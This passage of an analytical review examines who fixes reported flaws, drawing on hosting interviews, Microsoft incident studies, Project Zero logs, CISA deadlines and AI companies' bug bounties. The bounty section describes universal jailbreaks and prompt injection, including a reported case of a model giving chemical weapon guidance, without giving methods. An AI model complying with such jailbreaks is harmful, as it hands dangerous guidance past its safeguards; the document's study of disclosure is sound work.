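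Customers could also leave quarantine by pressing a button, without fixing anything, unless they had already been quarantined twice that month. Many evidently fixed the device anyway. Still, 16% of the customers who received a warning were unwilling to change how they used the device, and about 11% complained about the disruption.

Ownership was equally clear in all three groups, since each customer was responsible for a device at home. Before the provider cut the connection, customers lost almost nothing by waiting, because the attacks would have hit strangers. The extra fixes therefore came from a stronger incentive or a message that was harder to miss, not from clearer ownership.

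### Where hosting companies draw the line

Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) write in *Behind the Curtain* that fix rates for reported website flaws still average only 20% to 30%. To find out why, they interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. All but three knew about reports of flaws, and most dealt with them regularly.

Almost all of the interviewees said that they act when a customer's site is already doing harm, for example by hosting a fake bank login page. They remove the page or take the site offline, and tell the customer. If a report says only that a site has an exploitable weakness, they usually just forward it. One interviewee called this boundary "the infrastructure-customer divide". Hosting companies maintain the servers and operating systems, and they expect customers to look after the software that runs on top, including fixing its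 weaknesses.

Money explains much of this. Hosting is cheap, and a few minutes of a support agent's time can cost more than the customer pays. One interviewee, who worked in a unit of about 50 people with hundreds of thousands of clients, said that understanding each client's customised site would be madness. Hosting companies also worry about liability. Their duty typically ends once they have told the customer, but they may be liable if they change the customer's code and break the site. Some ask for a signed waiver before they touch anything. One web agency withheld updates to its publishing software from existing customers, partly so that they would buy a new installation.

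Hosting companies that do more in response to reports can also harm their customers. In an experiment that Cetin and colleagues describe, three of 22 hosting companies suspended a customer's site because of a false report.

These interviews give little support to the idea that reports are passed between departments. In the larger companies, a dedicated abuse team usually handles a report alone, and interviewees described no friction with other teams, perhaps because the abuse team can close a report as the customer's problem and has no need to argue with colleagues.

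Hosting companies see the customer as clearly responsible for the flaw. But they also describe these customers as careless and unskilled, and an owner who can't make the fix is one form of diffuse responsibility. The companies have an interest in describing customers this way. Some customers will not know that the fix is their job, and several companies mentioned customers who had expected more help than their contract included.

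### Machines that nobody claims

In the hosting interviews, both sides knew whose website it was, but Dutch municipalities and their shared response team often disagree about which machines belong to whom. Ethembabaoglu, van Wegberg and colleagues (2024) discovered this by accident in *The Unpatchables*. They had planned to ask IT staff why known vulnerabilities on their machines remained open, but when they sent out lists of the machines in advance, some staff replied that they had never heard of those machines.

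The researchers then compared the internet addresses that municipalities had registered with the response team against those that IT staff considered their own. The comparison covered 16 IT departments, which together serve 54 municipalities, and found 33 vulnerable machines. The response team and IT staff agreed on who owned only nine of them. The response team attributed another 18 to municipalities whose IT staff did not regard the machines as theirs. Staff accepted the other six as their own, but these were missing from the response team's list, so staff would have received no warning about them.

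The 18 machines went unclaimed for several reasons. Other departments had bought online services without telling the IT staff, who often had no clear process for registering them. Outside suppliers ran some systems and did not always allow the municipality to scan them or see their logs. *Patchwork security* likewise describes Dutch municipalities as outsourcing heavily and spreading responsibility for systems across departments. Sharing an IT organisation did not always help either. In one group of municipalities that did so, the staff who ran the infrastructure knew about vulnerable applications but couldn't update them, mainly because they could not predict how an update would affect dependent services.

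These 18 machines come closer to a direct observation of failures without an owner than anything in the notification experiments, but they don't show that the lack of an owner caused the delay. The nine machines with an undisputed owner were vulnerable too, in most cases because staff did not know about the problem. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many machines in each had already been fixed, and how quickly, but a scan for vulnerable machines leaves out machines that have already been fixed.

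### What carries over to machine learning

AI engineers described similar boundaries in interviews that David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published in 2023. Many of the 27 engineers thought that answering the questions in responsible AI guidelines was not their job or not within their power, and they often saw it as a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain. The interviews are old by the standards of the field. They also concern harms that a system might cause, and an engineer who feels no duty to anticipate a harm may still fix it promptly once someone reports it.

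The notification experiments changed who heard about a flaw but not anyone's formal responsibilities, so they don't measure how much faster a fix would come if somebody appointed an owner. They do show that a report sent to a party one step away from the owner often goes no further. The same should be true when a job applicant complains to an employer about a fault in a screening tool that the employer's supplier is responsible for.

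In some ways the applicant is worse off than the researchers, who could prove that each flaw existed, explain how to fix it and test from outside whether anyone had. The applicant has one rejection, which may have been correct, and cannot test the tool again. If operators ignore most reports that come with proof and instructions, I expect them to ignore a larger share of those that come with neither.

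But corrections can be easier to deliver in machine learning. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, much as the script's supplier repaired nine websites in a day. Customers who download a model and run it themselves have to install the correction, much like owners of WordPress sites. Stock and colleagues urged site owners to install updates that were available before the experiment began, but about three-quarters of the sites were still vulnerable a month later.

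## Incident records from cloud and AI services

Cloud operators record how a failure report moves between teams within a company, which the notification experiments could not track. When a service fails or slows, an engineer, a customer or an automated monitor opens an incident report, and a ticketing system logs which teams held it and for how long. The most detailed published analyses come from Microsoft, which withholds most absolute numbers, so many of the results are ratios.

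### Where the tenfold figure comes from

*An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) examined incident reports from 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype. Together, the 20 services had more than 20,000 teams. Teams reassigned 4.11% of reports at least once in one service and 91.58% in another. The share was below 10% in half of the services and above 40% in five.

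Chen, He and colleagues also report that reassignment multiplied triage time, the time from the report until the correct team receives it, by 10.16 on average. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites this as a tenfold rise in time to mitigate, and *Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) cites it as a tenfold rise in time to diagnosis, but Chen, He and colleagues measured neither. A tenfold rise in triage time can lengthen the whole incident by much less. For example, if triage normally takes five minutes of a two-hour incident, making it ten times as long adds 45 minutes, or 38%.

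The 10.16 may measure how often teams reassign reports rather than how much triage time reassignment adds. In all 20 services, the published multiple is almost exactly 100 divided by the percentage of reports reassigned. The service that reassigned 4.11% has a multiple of 24.32, and the one that reassigned 91.58% has a multiple of 1.09. This pattern would arise if the researchers divided the average triage time of reassigned reports by the average for all reports, and counted reports that went straight to the right team as taking no time. Suppose teams reassign ten reports in a hundred, and each of the ten takes an hour to reach the right team. The average over all hundred is six minutes, so the multiple is ten. It would still be ten if each had taken a week. The paper does not explain its calculation, but it is hard to see how else the two sets of numbers could match so closely.

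### Time spent with the wrong team

Gao and colleagues studied nine months of logs from the team that looks after the switches and routers in Microsoft's Azure data centres. Misdirected incidents took, on average, ten times as long to resolve as incidents that went straight to the responsible team.

Gao and colleagues warn that misdirected incidents may take longer simply because they are harder. Their logs allow a partial check, because they record how long each incident spent with each team. If misrouting alone had made a typical incident take ten times as long, the incident would have spent 90% of its time with the wrong teams. But only about a fifth of the networking team's misdirected incidents spent more than half their time with other teams. Sending the rest directly to the networking team would have saved at most half their time. A few incidents with very long delays at other teams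 could still account for much of the average, but difficulty probably explains much of the tenfold gap.

Perfect routing would cut the time to mitigate incidents by an estimated 32% for low-severity incidents and 47.4% for medium-severity ones. By that estimate, medium-severity incidents took about 1.9 times as long to mitigate as they would have with perfect routing. Misrouting caused this serious delay even though the teams all worked for the same company and shared a ticketing system.

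Even this estimate may be a little high, since it counts all the time a report spends with other teams as wasted. Customers often leave out information that engineers need, and the first teams to look at a report find and add it. Gao and colleagues tested routing software on customers' reports and concluded that it was best to let at least two teams investigate before using the software.

The researchers also read the records of 200 rerouted incidents to find out why so many teams were involved. In 122 of them, at least one team had joined unnecessarily because the failing service depended on something that team ran. For example, when a database stops responding, it is reasonable to suspect a network fault. These teams were working to rule themselves out, rather than waiting for somebody else to act as in the volunteer's dilemma. Some of the confusion was about ownership itself, though. In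 an accompanying survey of 27 network operators, respondents said it was hard to tell where each team's responsibility ended, especially in large organisations.

More teams join an investigation when none of them is at fault. The provider's engineers cannot see inside a customer's systems, so they can show that a fault lies there only by ruling out all of the provider's own. In one case, a customer could not connect to a shared file store. Engineers considered storage, switches, network links, the load balancer and the provider's firewalls before discovering that the customer had misconfigured its own firewall. In 28 of the 200 incidents, the customer had misconfigured something or overloaded its own machine, and the networking team had helped investigate all 28.

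The search model from the theory section predicts this. When one team is at fault, a report passes through half of the other teams on average before reaching it, but when no team is at fault, the report has to pass through all of them. Complaints about a model that is working as designed could also pass through every team.

### Calling every team at once

For high-severity incidents, perfect routing would save only 0.15% of the time to mitigate. Gao and colleagues explain that all teams take part in the most severe incidents from the start, so nobody has to find the right one first. Suppose there are ten candidate teams and each wrong one needs two hours to rule itself out. If they investigate one at a time, the right team waits nine hours on average. If all ten start together, the right team doesn't wait, but the other nine spend a total of 18 hours of team time, twice the average for taking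 turns. That is too much staff time to spend on every minor problem, such as a slow web page.

The earlier Microsoft study shows a similar gap between severity levels. Teams reassigned 41.42% of reports at the second-highest level but only 1.39% at the highest. Chen, He and colleagues do not explain the drop, but teams have little reason to reassign a report that everyone is already working on.

Involving many teams therefore need not cause delay if somebody has the authority to call on them all. In the volunteer's dilemma, each party is free to wait for the others, but a team ordered to investigate is not. Many software companies organise such responses with a version of incident command, which Californian firefighters developed in the 1970s. One commander assigns the tasks and makes the decisions regardless of whose component is broken, so work can begin before anyone establishes who is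 responsible for the fault. However, Gao and colleagues don't say who commanded Azure's most severe incidents, and the 0.15% measures only what better routing would add, not how much faster a commander makes the response.

Teams usually handle less severe incidents with an on-call roster. In Microsoft's system, as Pham and colleagues describe it, the roster generally lists a primary and a secondary engineer. If an urgent incident arrives and the primary engineer does not answer, the system calls the secondary, so neither has to guess whether the other will act. But the roster only names an owner within a team, and it is often harder to determine which team should respond. Nearly a third of the incidents that customers reported still moved from one team to another.

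### Generative AI services

A third Microsoft study covers services built on generative AI, such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use GPT models. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents at these services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other services. The generative AI incidents took 1.12 units of time to mitigate on average and the others 0.65, a difference of 72%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the ratio at 1.83, without explaining the discrepancy.)

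People, rather than automated monitors, found 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere. Many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service, and users were often the ones who noticed bad answers. Human reports are also harder to route. Among the generative AI incidents, teams reassigned 14.3% of those that people found and 9.3% of those that monitors found, partly because an automated alert usually identifies the failing service. Finding an owner may have taken up a good part of the extra time, and the reassignments and longer times appear together in the paper's introduction.

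A rough calculation suggests that the extra human detection in generative AI services lengthens incidents only slightly through reassignment. Assume, generously, that reassignment makes an incident ten times as long, and that the other services reassigned the same shares of human-found and monitor-found incidents. The overall reassignment rate is then 0.383 × 14.3% + 0.617 × 9.3% = 11.2% for generative AI, and 0.137 × 14.3% + 0.863 × 9.3% = 10.0% for the rest. If a directly routed incident lasts one unit, the mean is 1 + 9 × 0.112 = 2.01 units for generative AI and 1 + 9 × 0.100 = 1.90 for the rest, a difference of about 6%. A larger multiplier would increase this difference, but never beyond 12%, the relative difference between the two reassignment rates.

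The weak point is the second assumption, because the paper gives no reassignment rates for the other services. The result changes a lot if they were much lower:

| Reassignment rate assumed for other services | Basis | How much longer generative AI incidents would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | Same rates for each type of detection | 6% |
| 4.11% | Lowest of the 20 services in the 2019 study | 47% |
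| 1.8% | Whatever rate would explain the whole gap | 72% |

So reassignment could explain the whole gap only if the other services reassigned less than half as many reports as the best of the 20 services in the earlier study. The 47% in the second row also depends heavily on the multiplier of ten, and falls to 13% with a multiplier of three. Ticketing systems introduce an error in the opposite direction by missing some reassignments, since Gao and colleagues found that engineers sometimes hand over an incident without officially transferring it.

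Other figures in the paper also suggest causes other than ownership. Generative AI incidents took longer at every level of severity, and whether a person or a monitor had found them, so the larger share of human reports cannot fully explain the delay. They also took longer for every kind of remedy, and the remedies took more work. Engineers ended 54.7% of the other incidents with an improvised fix, but only 22.4% of the generative AI ones, which needed about three times as many code and configuration changes. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and they may have become easier to repair since.

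These records show how long mitigation took but can omit whether the underlying fault was ever corrected. Among the severe generative AI incidents that Chen, Yan and colleagues read in detail, bugs in code caused 21.5%, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% by changing code. They often rolled back to an earlier version or blocked whatever was overloading the service, and 19.7% of the incidents ended without intervention. A team might leave the underlying bug unfixed for months without changing the recorded time to mitigation.

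Ownership of an incident is harder to settle when customers run their own AI programs on rented hardware, because the provider cannot see how the customer has set up the job and the customer cannot inspect the machines. In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1,300 such incidents at Azure from April 2023 to March 2024 and, unusually, reported times in hours. The median time to mitigate was 52.5 hours and the mean was 83.0. In one incident, a user reported a graphics processor error that disappeared after a reboot and returned when training resumed. The processor was working, but the driver version in the user's software package did not match the one on the provider's virtual machine, so each side had only part of the evidence.

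Yang and colleagues blame much of the delay on vague reports and the correspondence needed to clarify them. They don't separate the time it took to find the right party from the time it took to repair the fault, so it isn't known how much of the two days was due to unclear ownership. More than half of the incidents were graphics processor failures, for which the provider was usually the obvious owner.

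### Bug reports and code ownership

Records of software bugs are better evidence about correction, because developers normally close a bug report when they have dealt with the cause. In 2009, Gaeul Jeong, Sunghun Kim and Thomas Zimmermann found that developers reassigned 37% to 44% of bug reports in the open-source projects Mozilla and Eclipse. They mapped who tended to pass reports to whom, so that a new report could skip the people who would only pass it on. In tests on 445,000 reports, using the map reduced the number of handoffs by up to 72%.

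Bug reports are sometimes reassigned for reasons other than unclear responsibility. In a 2011 study of Windows Vista bug reports, Philip Guo and colleagues listed five main reasons for reassignment, including finding the root cause, working out who owned the code, and balancing workloads. They also found that reassignment could be useful, since it is one way a report reaches the best person to fix the bug.

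There is also direct evidence that misdirected reports are harder to assign to the right team. Chen, He and colleagues trained six automatic methods, including the one by Jeong and colleagues, on past incident reports to identify the responsible team. The best method's first choice was correct for 71% of all reports, but for only 52% of those that people had initially sent to the wrong team. For the method by Jeong and colleagues, the figures were 68% and 51%. Workload and a wish to blame another department don't influence a program, so the most likely reason is that these reports contained poorer clues. The same poor clues would probably slow diagnosis after the report reached the right team.

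In 2011, Christian Bird and colleagues studied code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7 by measuring what share of the changes to each component came from its main contributor. Components with a dominant contributor had fewer failures, and those with many minor contributors had more. This suggests that concentrated ownership prevents faults, or at least is associated with fewer of them, but it doesn't show that anyone fixes the remaining faults sooner. The measure is also based on past changes, and a component's main contributor may since have moved to another team.

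Ownership is only one of many factors that affect how long a report stays open. In *An Empirical Study on the Capability of LLMs in Decomposing Bug Reports* (2025), reports with no assigned priority took the longest to resolve. Developers resolved bugs that blocked other work much sooner than other severe bugs, but they also resolved the lowest-priority bugs quickly because these were typically simple. A missing priority may mean that no one has triaged the report, which would make it a sign of diffuse responsibility, or just that the project doesn't use the field consistently.

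In machine learning projects, the cause of a fault is often outside the code. Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, read 100 closed issue reports from four open-source projects (TensorFlow, scikit-learn, MLflow and AutoGPT). Of the 64 issues that concerned machine learning components, 28 (44%) required changes to something other than production code, such as training data, prompts, settings or the software environment. By contrast, 83% of the issues unrelated to machine learning needed only code changes. In a company, different teams may own the data, the prompts and the code, so a record of who wrote the code would point to the wrong owner for many of these faults.

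Checking a fix can also take longer. In one TensorFlow issue, developers struggled to tell whether a patch had improved a model's accuracy because repeated runs gave inconsistent results. Adnan and colleagues did not measure how long fixes took, and a sample of closed issues leaves out those nobody resolved.

### Software that picks the owner

The best way to tell whether unclear ownership or technical difficulty is delaying fixes is to change how reports are assigned and see whether fixes speed up. Automated routing tools do roughly this. Microsoft has used DeepTriage, which recommends a team for each incident, since October 2017, and thousands of its teams rely on it daily.

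Gao and colleagues instead gave the networking team its own program, a "Scout", which reads the team's monitoring data and predicts whether an incident belongs to it. Of the incidents the Scout assigned to the team, 97.5% did belong to it, compared with 87.2% for the existing process. They estimate that the Scout could shorten 65% of misdirected incidents, but this estimate comes from a simulation that compares what happened with what would have happened if engineers had followed its predictions. In practice, engineers saw its output as a suggestion, and some became reluctant to rely on it after it was wrong about a few incidents whose cause they already knew.

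*Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a newer system tested in real use, uses AI agents to represent the engineering teams. Each agent looks up its own team's logs, adds what it finds to the incident report and votes on which team should handle the incident. At six services, the average time from the report to its assignment to the correct team was 18% to 91% lower in the three months after the system was introduced than in the three months before.

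There was no comparison with similar services that lacked the system, so a change in staffing or in the mix of incidents could account for some of the improvement. The savings also bear little relation to how accurately the system chose. The service where its first choice was right 92% of the time saved 18%, while one where it was right 64% of the time saved 72%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the speed of an automatic decision, or from the information the agents attach, rather than from naming the right owner.

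Reaching the owner sooner matters only if the harm also ends sooner, and published evidence on this is limited. Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* reports that one team cut its time to mitigate by 38%. Six teams were using the system by January 2025, but Microsoft gives no figure for the other five. The 38% is consistent with the 32% and 47.4% that Gao and colleagues expected from perfect routing. *Intelligent Triage* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later tool also reduced time to mitigate at Azure over more than six months of use.

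A company with such a tool could run a much better test by showing its recommendation for a random half of incidents and hiding it for the rest. Hard and easy incidents would then fall evenly between the two groups, so any difference in the time to mitigate would be due to the tool. The test would still cover only teams that share a ticketing system. When the fault lies with another organisation, Azure's support staff have to contact it and wait for an answer.

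## Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounty records

When a fault lies with another organisation, no shared ticketing system records how long the fix took. Security flaws are an exception, because outsiders find many of them and keep their own records. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, sets a deadline and publishes the details later, so the dates of the report and the fix become public.

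### What disclosure puts on record

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a security flaw reports it to the vendor, meaning the company or open-source project that maintains the software. The vendor confirms the flaw and releases a fix, and then the details become public. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors' software, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose *CVD Guide* dates its coordination work to its founding in 1988.

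Finders of software flaws set their own deadlines. Anthropic, which reports flaws in other people's software to its maintainers, aims to publish after seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

Disclosure records avoid two of the problems with incident data. The timeline starts when the finder sends the report, so the vendor cannot start it late, and reports that never lead to a fix can stay in the records. But the records show little about the search for whoever is responsible for the faulty code, since a professional researcher has usually worked that out before sending the report.

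In 2010, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang measured how publishing a software flaw affects how quickly the vendor patches it. Using flaws and patch dates from CERT/CC and the public database SecurityFocus, they estimated a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment before and after the flaw became public. Publication multiplied that chance by nearly 2.5. If the daily chance is otherwise constant, publication would cut an average patch time of 50 days to about 20.

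The estimate is observational and may partly reflect flaws that became public because attackers were already using them, which vendors would have hurried to patch anyway. Still, the same vendor was responsible for the patch before and after publication, and only the risk of waiting increased. If the estimate is even roughly right, much of the earlier delay came from vendors that knew the job was theirs and gave it a low priority. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, similarly found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure.

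### When several vendors share a flaw

Software companies reuse each other's code, so several companies may each have to fix the same flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of competition by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. A vendor's patch time depended both on direct rivals with the same flaw and on vendors in other markets that shared it.

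When a vulnerability affects several vendors' products, each vendor has to patch its own and can't leave the work to another, so these cases don't test the volunteer's dilemma. One vendor's patch can also put pressure on the others, since it may show attackers what to look for in products that are still vulnerable.

Flaws in shared code get fixed at different times in different programs. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, using data from 8.4 million computers. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared. The two programs' patches for the same flaw came out a median of 11 days and at most 118 days apart.

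Unclear ownership cannot explain all of that lag, because some of the programs that shared code came from the same company. One flaw affected both Adobe's document reader and its Flash plug-in at a time when only the reader updated itself silently, so a user could have the fix in one program and not the other.

### The upstream patch gap

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix what it finds. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. Tim Willis, who leads the team, wrote in July 2025 that this was not enough when the vendor supplies a component. A chip designer may have a corrected driver ready, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's maker puts that driver into an update. Willis calls the delay between the supplier's fix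 and its arrival in the finished product the "upstream patch gap".

Project Zero therefore began a trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. This is meant to tell downstream companies that a fix is coming, so they can press the supplier for it. In the notification experiments' terms, Project Zero still reports to the owner of the flaw, but also alerts the parties who must deliver the fix.

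By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's log of that year's reports listed 57 fixes. Sorting them by recipient gives these medians:

| Recipient of the report | Fixes | Median days to fix | Fixes with a date for the first protected device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source components (Linux kernel, FreeType, libheif, Brotli) | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Adobe, mostly its toolkit for raw photographs | 9 | 42 | 0 |
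| Suppliers of graphics chips (Imagination, Samsung Semiconductor) | 6 | 88 | 0 |
| Firms that ship to users (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Samsung Mobile) | 31 | 59 | 11 |

The 26 fixes from component suppliers took a median of about 30 days, half the median for firms that ship to users. Suppliers were also faster in Google Project Zero's log of 2025 reports, where their nine fixes took a median of 61 days, compared with about 86 days for 28 fixes from firms that ship to users.

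These medians leave out reports that never led to a fix. By 3 November, 46 of the reports from 2026 were at least 90 days old. Vendors had fixed 37 of them in time, three late and six not at all. All six unfixed flaws were in phones or phone software, five in Google's own products. If those six count as slower than every fix, the median for these 46 reports is 31 days for suppliers and 76 days for firms that ship to users.

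Suppliers don't necessarily protect people sooner, because a supplier's fix date is the day it had a patch to offer other companies, whereas Apple's or Microsoft's is normally the day users could install one. Firms that ship to users also tend to release fixes in batches. Samsung Mobile's eight fixes in 2026 came out on two dates, so some may have been ready weeks earlier. The suppliers also differ far more from each other than from the firms they supply. FreeType, which draws fonts, fixed all four of its flaws within four days, while the graphics chip suppliers took about three months.

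The log has a column for the date the first known user device received protection, which is needed to measure the upstream patch gap. All 11 of the 2026 fixes with such a date came from firms that ship to users, and each device was protected on the day of the fix. For the 26 supplier fixes, the entry is "Unknown". The 2025 log shows one gap, of 21 days, between a Samsung Mobile fix on 7 October and the first protected phone on 28 October, but Samsung made both the fix and the phone. After 15 months of the trial, the public log still cannot show how long a fix takes to pass from one company to the next, possibly because downstream companies do not have to tell Project Zero when a fix arrives.

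Single ownership does not guarantee a quick fix. In the 2025 log, three flaws in BigWave, which The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week* describes as apparently an internal Google product, took 199 to 201 days to fix, even though Google's own team had reported them and the fix did not depend on any other company.

Fixes to AI models can also reach users late, even when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Many developers let business customers stay on a specific version of a model so that the customers' products behave predictably. Those customers may have to test and adopt a newer version before their users benefit from a fix. The developer can protect those users sooner by filtering the model's inputs or outputs.

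### Deadlines for flaws under attack

Once a fix exists, someone still has to install it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Since November 2021, a binding directive has required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date.

Agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, according to CISA figures that SecurityWeek reported. The security ratings firm Bitsight found a much larger difference when it looked beyond the government. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw, as The Record reported, and they fixed listed flaws 3.5 times as fast as others, which puts the median for unlisted flaws at around 600 days. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadline. Attackers are exploiting every flaw in the catalogue and most flaws outside it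 are less urgent, so organisations would probably fix the listed ones faster even without a deadline.

Comparing organisations is more informative than comparing flaws. The number of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% among federal agencies, which have to meet the deadlines, and by 31% among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which can read the same catalogue but don't have to act on it. The two groups also differ in staff, budgets and equipment, so the directive may not account for the whole difference. If it accounts for a good part, it did so without penalties for missing a date, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, though agencies did have to report their progress. That would fit the theoretical prediction that naming who must act can work without changing the penalties, but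 having to report progress is also a form of pressure.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) directed agencies to fix high-risk flaws first and put off low-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the shortest deadline is three days. The directive does not bind the contractors that often run agencies' systems. Agencies must instead review their contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, has made matching rules mandatory for those services from 7 December 2026. The obligation starts with the agency using the system and reaches its suppliers through contracts and approvals.

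A deadline of this kind works best when a patch is already available and the operator only has to install it. If a hiring tool discriminates, its deployer may have no patch to install. A three-day deadline could still make the deployer switch the tool off, which would mitigate the harm, but only the developer could meet a deadline for correcting the tool.

### What AI companies will accept

A bug bounty's scope defines which failures outsiders can be paid for reporting. It also roughly indicates who inside the company expects to handle them. Unlike an in-scope flaw, which a team is ready to handle, a flaw outside the scope may have no obvious recipient.

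Much of the dispute over scope concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, compared how the leading developers handle reports of them. Both authors work with organisations that find such flaws, and Gleave's tests models for several developers, so they write as reporters with complaints and not as neutral observers. Their account and the companies' own rules give this picture:

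| Company | What its bounties cover | Where other reports about model behaviour go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked AI agents, leaked proprietary information, evasion of account controls; universal jailbreaks on biology in a private programme | Case-by-case review, if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a definite remedy |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, under a confidentiality agreement | An open, unpaid channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5; personal contacts for much else |
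| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Feedback buttons inside the product |
| Microsoft | Security flaws in its AI products | A general reporting portal, under "AI derived harm"; flaws in OpenAI's models go to OpenAI |

OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety bounty in March for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Its safety and security teams both triage reports and may pass them to each other "depending on scope and ownership". A hijacking of an AI agent counts only if it works at least half the time. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This sensibly screens out reports nobody can act on, but it favours failures that already have a clear owner. A bias that arises from the data, the model and the product's settings together would be hard to submit.

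Microsoft's bug bounties treat other organizations' conventional code and models differently. In December 2025 Microsoft announced that it would pay for reports of serious flaws affecting its online services even if another company or an open-source project owns the code (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software*). A researcher who finds such a flaw no longer has to work out who owns the code. But the rules of Microsoft's AI bounty tell researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A user of a Microsoft product may have no way to tell whether a bad answer came from OpenAI's model or from something Microsoft built around it.

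SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections, in which hidden text hijacks a model. Google says that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a bounty is the wrong format. If so, no single team could fix one of these issues when it receives a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Google and its critics may both be right about different failures. A company can often mitigate a particular jailbreak quickly by adding a filter, but the model's underlying weakness remains.

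Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons. They got no acknowledgement, no way to follow the report, and nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad response. The bounty rules at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, direct model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did or whether nobody read the report.

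A company's silence may also be deliberate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a written report of a risk could later help someone sue the developer for negligence, which gives the company a reason not to acknowledge it. They also argue that companies open reporting channels more in response to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. Anthropic created its cyberattack channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. Researchers can use that channel without a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. Those who report jailbreaks on biological weapons, arguably a graver risk, still have to accept much stricter terms.

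None of these four companies appears to publish how long it takes to fix flaws reported through its AI bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also conclude that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly developers respond. OpenAI will pay up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, but without published fix times, outsiders cannot check whether reports within scope lead to faster fixes than reports outside it.

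### Bounties for bias

In 2021, Twitter ran what it called the first bounty for algorithmic bias. It covered a model that selected which part of a photograph to show in a preview. Entrants received the code and had about a week to demonstrate harms. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the model favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

The bounty was unusually broad because Twitter asked for harms rather than security flaws, but it did not lead to the fix. Users had complained publicly about the cropping in September 2020, and Twitter stopped cropping most photographs in its phone apps in May 2021, nearly three months before the contest. The company's own tests had found differences by race and sex, and it concluded that people should choose how to crop their own pictures. The mitigation came about eight months after the complaints, even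 though one company controlled the model, the product and the decision.

### One report for many companies

Entries to Twitter's contest concerned one company's model, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a flaw in a widely used model may appear in every product built on it. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find AI flaws often tell only one vendor, because they noticed the problem in one system and are not checking whether others share it. She also thinks it likely that many flaws go unreported. This is a practitioner's impression, without counts, but an earlier paper by CERT/CC staff supports a related point. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* says there was no clear line of communication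 between the academics who study flaws in machine learning algorithms and the people who run systems that use them.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending the process for disclosing security vulnerabilities to other machine learning failures, with an independent panel to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw. The panel could rule on mistakes that a developer excuses as part of the expected error rate.

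In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers acting in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every affected company. Longpre told Stanford HAI that people who find flaws either email the developer privately or shame it on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

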